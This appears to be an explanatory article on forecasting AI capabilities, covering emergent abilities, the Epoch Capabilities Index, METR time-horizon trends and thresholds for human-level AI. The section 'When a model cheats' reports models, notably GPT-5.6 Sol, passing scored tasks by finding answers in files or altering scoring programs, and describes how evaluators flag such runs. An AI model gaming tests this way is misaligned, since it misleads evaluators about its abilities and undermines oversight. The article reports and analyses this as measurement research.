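The study also put human-level performance on BIG-Bench at a score of 80%. It predicted that models would reach that score at about 6 × 10^25 operations of scaled compute, with a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26. The second figure is more than eight times the first, or over a year of growth in the largest training runs, whose compute grows fivefold a year. The forecast is fairly precise for this field, but it covers only a score on one set of tasks.

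### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about the erratic single tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected many examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance across a range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities really arrive like this, extrapolating a smooth trend would not predict them.

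Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The expected score is then p^10, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, and 60% when p is 0.95. As p increases steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

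"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, and the sudden jumps in performance became smooth improvements. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

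One reply is that the harsh score is often the one that matters, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. A smooth rise in p also helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because if the forecast for p is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the score could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Scores on multiple-choice tests are even harder to predict. Schaeffer and others later showed that these scores depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, which is consistent with the large errors in Epoch's study.

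Schaeffer's team were probably right about why most of the jumps occur, but Wei's team were still roughly right that forecasters can't predict them, at least when the only evidence is a pass rate near zero. Averaging over many tasks helps because the jumps come at different points, so the average rises gradually. Forecasts of general progress can therefore be decent while forecasts of any particular ability, such as designing a useful experiment, remain poor.

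### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average stops working when some of its tests saturate, or when different models have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve both problems. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

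score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A high slope means the questions are about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability. A low slope means the test mixes easy and hard questions.

Two models and two tests are enough to show how overlapping results tie the scale together. Suppose these are the scores:

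| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |

Set the difficulty of test X to 0 and its slope to 1. Turning the formula around gives

α(C − D) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

On test X the right-hand side is 0 for model A and about 2 for model B, so their capabilities are 0 and 2. On test Y it is about −2 for A and −1 for B. The two-unit difference in capability corresponds to a one-unit difference in the right-hand side, so Y has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4.

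Now a third model takes only test Y and scores 73%. The right-hand side is 1, so the model's capability is 6. The formula predicts that it would score 99.8% on test X, which is too close to the maximum to distinguish it from a much stronger model. Test Y is hard enough to separate the two, and the older models that took both tests put Y on the same scale as X. But this link is only as accurate as the older models' scores. If model A had scored 10% on test Y instead of 12%, the third model's capability would come out at 5.3.

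Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect them to one another. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into the method. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

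The example had to fix the numbers for test X by hand because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho's team anchored the scale to a common-sense test called WinoGrande. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* instead anchors the public index to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. Over those 20 points, models' scores rose from 7% to 87% on the mock AIME and from 1% to 25% on the easier FrontierMath tiers.

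The index inherits some of the problems of its tests. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because almost no model has scored above the flat bottom of the curve. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A single number also can't show a model's particular strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap of about five months at the recent rate of progress.

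### Detecting an acceleration

A forecaster can use a scale like this to check whether progress has sped up, which raw scores can't show because each test's score curve bends in its own way. Ho and colleagues first tried this on simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. They generated test scores from the models, fitted the index, and looked for a break in the trend. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method found the break within two to three months.

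However, the method also detected a break 38% of the time, on average, when the simulated models did not accelerate. If a forecaster initially thinks a doubling is 50% likely, and the method never misses a real one, a detected break should raise the forecaster's estimate only to 72%.

On the real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just under the doubling that Ho's team had set as their threshold. Alone, this would be weak evidence of acceleration, but growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, and reasoning models are a plausible cause.

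The break also shows that a trend can fit past data well and still mislead. Ho's team refit the trend using only models released before September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose this cutoff to be as unfavorable to the forecast as possible, so the small error is mildly encouraging. But the earlier trend gave no sign that its slope was about to change.

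### The trend in late 2026

Epoch AI updated the public trend with data from 1 September 2026. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch analysis, which used data going back to 2021 and split them at April 2024, had found a rise of about 15 points a year after that date and 8 before it. The way the data are chosen and split has little effect on the recent rate but changes the size of the acceleration.

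Each line runs through the models that held the record on release, of which there were 13 with reasoning and 10 without. Here are some of the reasoning models, with the newest record added:

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
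| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It is at the top of the trend's 90% range for that date, about 164 to 174, and roughly five months ahead of the trend line. It may be a sign that progress is speeding up again, but Bogaart et al. caution that it is a single data point. Short stretches of this series can lead to very different conclusions. No model released between Fable 5 and mid-August beat Fable 5's score, so a forecaster who looked only at those two months would have seen no progress, whereas the rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was about 28 points a year.

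A model's score can also change over time. Lee's analysis put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, but by November its score was 169, a difference equivalent to 11 weeks of progress. Epoch had switched to a Bayesian method, which gives better estimates of uncertainty, but Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the stronger models by only about one point on average. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that a score of exactly 100% implies infinite capability in the basic formula, so the analyst has to replace it with something slightly lower. Choosing 99.9% instead of 99% adds 2.3 to α(C − D), as much as raising a score from 50% to 91%. Choices like this will matter more as more tests saturate.

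### Why the index doesn't stop at human level

At 14 points a year, the trend reaches 200 in early 2029. The index doesn't show whether a model at 200 would be human-level. Its formula contains only the difference between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, and capability can keep rising as long as people write harder tests. People could take the tests too, but someone would still have to decide whose results to use and what score counts as human-level. A model at 200 would probably get nearly everything right on today's benchmarks, so its exact score would depend on tests that don't exist yet.

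The straight line doesn't prove that progress is steady, since rescaling the index would bend it without changing any predicted score. Equal gains on the index multiply a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, but they may not add equally to how much of a scientist's or lawyer's work the model can do.

Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to make the index's numbers more meaningful. One is to compare them with the gap between familiar models. Their trend implied that the best model in October 2028 would be ahead of the best model of late 2025 by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The other is to convert the index into time horizons, with which it correlates well. This gave a time horizon of about 17 weeks for the same date. With either method, a forecaster still has to decide what size of gap or length of time horizon amounts to human level.

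A record index score doesn't show that a model can work at a human level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

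## Projecting from the length of tasks models can do

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons have a concrete unit, the working time of a skilled person. Forecasters can extend METR's trend to estimate when models will handle tasks that take a person a week or a month.

In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The name is slightly misleading, because a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work for two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they get right.

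### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 66 new short tasks plus longer ones from two sets, RE-Bench and HCAST. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks range from looking up a fact to work that takes a person more than a day, and a program can score the results.

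METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the human time is 60 minutes.

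The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each run counts as a success or a failure, however long the model took. METR fits an S-curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so nine variants of one task together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

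The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 50%. At that point the left side of the formula is zero, so t equals 2^(a ÷ b). METR uses release dates only at the end, when it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons plotted against those dates. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

At 80% success the left side of the formula is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

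50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 2^(1.39 ÷ b)

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. That ratio of 5.5 implies that b is about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little under half. On this curve, GPT-5 succeeds 64% of the time on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of the time on tasks twice as long.

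The curve is this shallow because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If the time people take predicted difficulty perfectly, success would drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero at a single length, and the two horizons would be almost equal. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

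Most other models are similarly consistent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's data on 26 models and found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, the kind of curve METR uses would predict about 60%. So a 50% horizon mostly means that the model can do around half the tasks of that length, and rerunning it on the others helps less than it would if the runs were independent.

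Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by only about nine months if horizons double every 3.6 months. The 5.5-fold gap between the two horizons is about two and a half doublings. Requiring 99% would delay the date by about two and a half years. Extrapolating the fitted curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend but doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

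The shape of the curve matters a lot at these extremes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a simpler model, in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two methods ranked the AI models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25, and the 99% horizon would be two minutes instead of half a minute.

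### From seven months to less than four

Kwa, West and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. These are some of the 50% horizons on the new tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who now works at METR.

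| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

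METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks, along with open-ended ones that call for judgment, on which models did worse. Across the old and new tasks, the length of tasks models can do doubled about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

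Forty hours is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon, or almost three doublings. At one doubling every seven months, reaching it would have taken until the middle of 2027.

### What changes the slope

The choice of start date alone can more than halve the doubling time. METR's January figures, with 95% intervals where it gave them, were:

| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
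| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two numbers in the top row match partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks.

Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 wanted to know when models would reach a horizon of 171 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is five doublings from Opus 4.5. If each doubling took 196 days, models would get there in the middle of 2028. At 131 days per doubling, they would get there in September 2027, and at 89 days, in February 2027.

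New tasks also changed the slope. Moving to version 1.1 lowered the estimates for two older models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend line steeper, even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It considers the new collection better overall but admits it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

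The agreement between the two versions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the models. On the original tasks, this moved o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the margins of error, and METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance. But a horizon measures a model together with its tools and instructions, so changing the software can change the horizon.

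Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the trend. METR compared three shapes on data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025. In a linear trend, horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year. In an exponential trend, they double at regular intervals. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling took seven months, the horizon would become infinite after 14 months. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejected an S-shaped trend, because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

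That comparison ended before most of the recent fast growth. A fall in doubling time from seven months to about four could mean a single switch to a faster exponential, or a gradual acceleration that is slower than the hyperbola implies. The difference matters a great deal for long projections. The November estimate of 3.6 months weakly favours the switch. If doubling times were shrinking continuously, that would be surprisingly long, since METR had already estimated 2.9 months (89 days) in January for models since 2024.

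Others expected growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, gave 2026 or 2027 as the best guess for when. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning, and could not do so for much longer once this was a sizable share of their total compute. Commenters pointed out that 80% horizons had already returned to a slower trend after o3, and some suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% figures. The November result shows no sign of a slowdown, though 2027 has not yet begun.

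### Equal multiples of time are not equally hard

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that lengthening a task from three minutes to thirty makes it as much harder for a model as lengthening it from thirty minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They used a spline, which is a flexible curve, and fitted the same one for all the models.

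In this collection, difficulty for the models rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A slight improvement in a model's abilities could therefore increase its horizon tenfold within that range.

To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves predicted better than the standard method on all 12 measures they tried, although the uncertainty for most individual models was too large to show a difference. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the period around GPT-4. The corrected horizon was outside METR's 95% interval for some of these models, but the horizon barely changed for the strongest models.

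This weakens the trend less than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, those estimates matched METR's almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart is good evidence that ability on these tasks has grown steadily, but weaker evidence about the exact number of minutes, at least for the older models.

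The finding matters more for projections, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in version 1.1. If difficulty levels off again between, say, one week and two months, horizons could pass quickly through that range with little improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, the trend could stall while models keep improving at the same rate.

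### Errors in the human times

Each horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, and METR treats these times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in these times included, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. If METR had systematically picked people who were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be too short or too long by a factor of up to 2.3.

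Leaving out failed attempts also biases the horizons. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and the other two give up after six. METR records three hours, although a typical person from that group would probably need longer. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because if all human times are wrong by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic chart shifts by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

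Even an error confined to the longest tasks would have to be large to change the estimated growth rate much. Horizons grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, or 7.7 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks were only half what an ordinary expert needs, horizons would actually have doubled 8.7 times in the same period, and the doubling time would be just over a tenth shorter. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth rate more than any single horizon.

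METR's task times come from professionals with no background on the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks an expert who already knew the project would probably be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an engineer who has known the codebase for years does in a day.

### Too few long tasks

The time horizons of the newest models depend on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to make and the most expensive to time. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

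*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original collection, noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for recent models. Solving nine of these tasks instead of seven raises a model's success rate at that length from 50% to 64%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that is equivalent to doubling the horizon, although results on shorter and longer tasks would reduce the effect. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises. The critique argued that companies deliberately train models in these skills for commercial reasons, so progress on these tasks may not carry over to other work.

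The top of the 95% interval is 2.7 times the bottom for o3, 4.3 times for Opus 4.5, and more than 12 times for Opus 4.6. A factor of 12 is over three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is about four months of progress below the 12-hour estimate, and the top is about nine months above it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few tasks were left that it never solved. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

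When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to address this. They should make it easier to tell the leading models apart, but some would take people weeks, so timing several experts on each would be very expensive.

### When a model cheats

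A model can also sometimes pass an automatically scored task without doing it, for example by finding the answer in a file or changing the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores.

This works if cheating is rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a usable horizon. To see why, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR throws those runs out. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a success rate of 80% instead of 40% would make the horizon nine times as long.

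Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheated as a success, count it as a failure, or throw it out, but none of these options is clearly right. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Throwing out such runs can also distort the result, because models may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. If stronger models find more ways to cheat, the trend will increasingly depend on how evaluators score cheating, or will lack estimates for the leading models.

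### Horizons in other kinds of work

In a 2025 comparison for METR, Kwa and Cheng estimated horizons outside METR's own tasks by converting results from other benchmarks into human time, in areas such as science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew exponentially in most of these areas, often about as fast as in software, though self-driving improved much more slowly. The lengths of the horizons differed enormously between areas. On tests where the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. If both kinds of horizon double every four months, computer use is about two years behind.

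In some areas the method hardly works. Kwa and Cheng found that the time humans took to answer questions about videos had little to do with whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar problem in a broad range of economically useful tasks. You can still fit a curve and calculate a horizon in such cases, but the number doesn't mean much because longer tasks are barely harder for models.

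METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The speed-up since 2024 may also be uneven across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style projections with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's METR figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly. At the current rate, a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would by itself delay the projected date by about a year and a half. But Naam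 found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

### Tasks too long to be a single task

Extending the trend soon gives horizons of months and years, and it isn't clear that tasks that long exist in the sense METR needs. METR's tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems would count as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. A typical long task would be tracking down faults in a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

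Cotra doubts that many long tasks are indivisible. An hour of debugging is hard to split among five people because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and one that takes several years almost always consists of smaller pieces for different teams. If she is right, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some models planning the work and assigning it to others. The horizon would then jump from weeks to years instead of growing steadily.

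Cotra thinks splitting a large project into separate tasks for models probably won't fully work, because people on such a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written plans don't capture. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers with no overview to finish it. But models can do tedious work at low cost, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and the approach might still work for many software projects.

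## Deciding what level counts as human-level general intelligence

To predict a date for AGI from a trend in time horizons, a forecaster must first decide how long a horizon AGI requires, which depends on how they define AGI.

Sarma and colleagues list eight common definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, without specifying how much counts as "most". A stricter standard, top-expert-dominating AI, requires a system to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other definitions require an AI to pursue complex goals without instructions on how to reach them, to do original science, or to take over nearly all AI research. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society rather than its abilities. An AI could take over AI research but still be bad at legal work, so these milestones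 may arrive years apart.

A forecaster also has to say whether the date is when the capability exists only inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into widely used products, or when it measurably affects productivity or jobs.

### A month of work or a year of work

80,000 Hours thinks that a model able to do monthlong tasks on METR's tests may be nearly as productive as a human machine learning engineer. A model that could do yearlong coding tasks could probably also do messier office work lasting days or weeks, which 80,000 Hours considers not quite AGI. This gives two possible thresholds, tasks that take a full-time worker a month (about 167 hours) and tasks that take a year (about 2,000 hours).

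80,000 Hours puts the best models of September 2026 at three hours with 80% success. The distance to a threshold is

doublings = log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

A month is therefore log₂(167 ÷ 3) = 5.8 doublings away, and a year is log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) = 9.4. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the dates:

| Threshold | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months (August 2028) | 41 months (February 2030) |
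| A year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months (November 2029) | 66 months (March 2032) |

Raising the threshold from one month to one year makes it 12 times as long but adds only 14 months to the projection at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Switching from the faster rate to the slower one adds 17 months for the one-month threshold and 28 for the one-year threshold.

The starting point is probably out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR had already measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by 8 May. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the best models reached about six hours by September, and the dates in that column should be four months earlier. The three-hour measurement is also uncertain, and if it were wrong by a factor of four,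 the dates would move by two doublings, or 8 to 14 months.

The example also uses rounded growth rates for 50% horizons and assumes that 80% horizons grow equally fast. METR's doubling time since 2019 is closer to six and a half months than seven, which would make the last date in the table five months earlier.

A much bigger omission is the possibility that the rate will change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow, yet still gave a median of about three years to AGI. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration instead compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

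The example covers only software tasks that a program can score. METR notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no such scoring rule, and that models do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole.

### How long a horizon full automation needs

Horizons of a month and a year are convenient round numbers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) instead starts from a milestone, the Automated Coder, and estimates the horizon it requires. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

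In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the group added new models and switched to METR's newer tasks. Together these changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

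Revising a threshold after seeing what a model can do is reasonable, since nobody knew in advance what a model with a 12-hour horizon would be like to work with. But Opus 4.6 then affected the forecast twice, by adding a new point to the trend and by lowering the threshold. A forecaster who does this should be equally willing to raise the threshold when a model with a long horizon disappoints. In Hong's tests, the best models did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard, which is some reason to think that a given horizon indicates less ability than it appears to.

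Lifland's median requirement was 125 years. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland calculated how this difference affects Kokotajlo's date. With Lifland's slightly longer doubling time of 4.5 months, the group's model gave October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 moved the date to December 2029. The seven extra doublings would take 31 months on a constant trend, but they take only 14 in the model because the doublings get shorter. The threshold therefore matters less in forecasts that expect progress to speed up more.

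Part of the disagreement is about how to count work that people do in parallel. A project that occupies 125 engineers for a year could count as a 125-year coding task, by total labour, or a one-year task, by the calendar. Lifland also sets a higher reliability requirement for the Automated Coder than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo adds that AI may not need to handle the longest tasks at first if it improves quickly enough to be ready for each one when it comes up. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument.

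A required horizon also means little without a success rate and a type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its forecast for a 90% success rate on the same kind of task was more like hours or days. So a forecaster who requires a one-year horizon could think that models will reach it in 2026 or that they are still many doublings away, depending on the success rate.

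One commenter on the blog objected that no company will ever face the choice that defines the Automated Coder, so even the forecasters could disagree about whether it had arrived. Kokotajlo's group acknowledged the problem and said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. In a later update, the AI Futures Project called the reliance on horizons a serious weakness because it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to the milestone. The group now also uses revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

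### Compute that matches the brain

Cotra's 2020 model, known as "biological anchors", estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford that much. Its lowest estimate is based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, and its highest on the computation all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. The estimates in between are for training a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a human brain.

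The neural network estimates depend heavily on the "effective horizon length". This is how long a model has to act before the training process can tell whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. It is not the same as METR's time horizon, despite the name. When a model predicts text, feedback comes with the next token. When it runs a business, a bad decision might not show up for months. In simplified form,

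training compute = operations per second × seconds per sample × number of samples

Suppose a model does 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^14 training samples. If each sample lasts one second, training takes 10^30 operations. If each lasts a day, it takes 8.6 × 10^34. Even if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the larger amount would come within reach 4.6 years after the smaller. Nobody has measured the effective horizon length of being a scientist or a manager, so the forecaster has to guess both that and how much computation the brain does.

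Today's training combines both cases. Pre-training gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning on a long task may give a single score at the end. A pre-trained model already has many of the skills it needs, so it probably requires far fewer long samples than a model trained from scratch. If so, a calculation that applies the long horizon to all training greatly overstates the threshold.

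The approach also assumes that compute is the main thing missing. It could be too optimistic, because developers with as much compute as a brain may still not know how to train a model that uses it as well, or too pessimistic, because a model might do most valuable work with much less computation than people use. Sarma and colleagues report that Cotra's original median was around 2050, and that putting newer data on compute and efficiency into such models gives a central estimate of around 2030.

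### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate across people. Evaluators test models on tasks adapted from human cognitive tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

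| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
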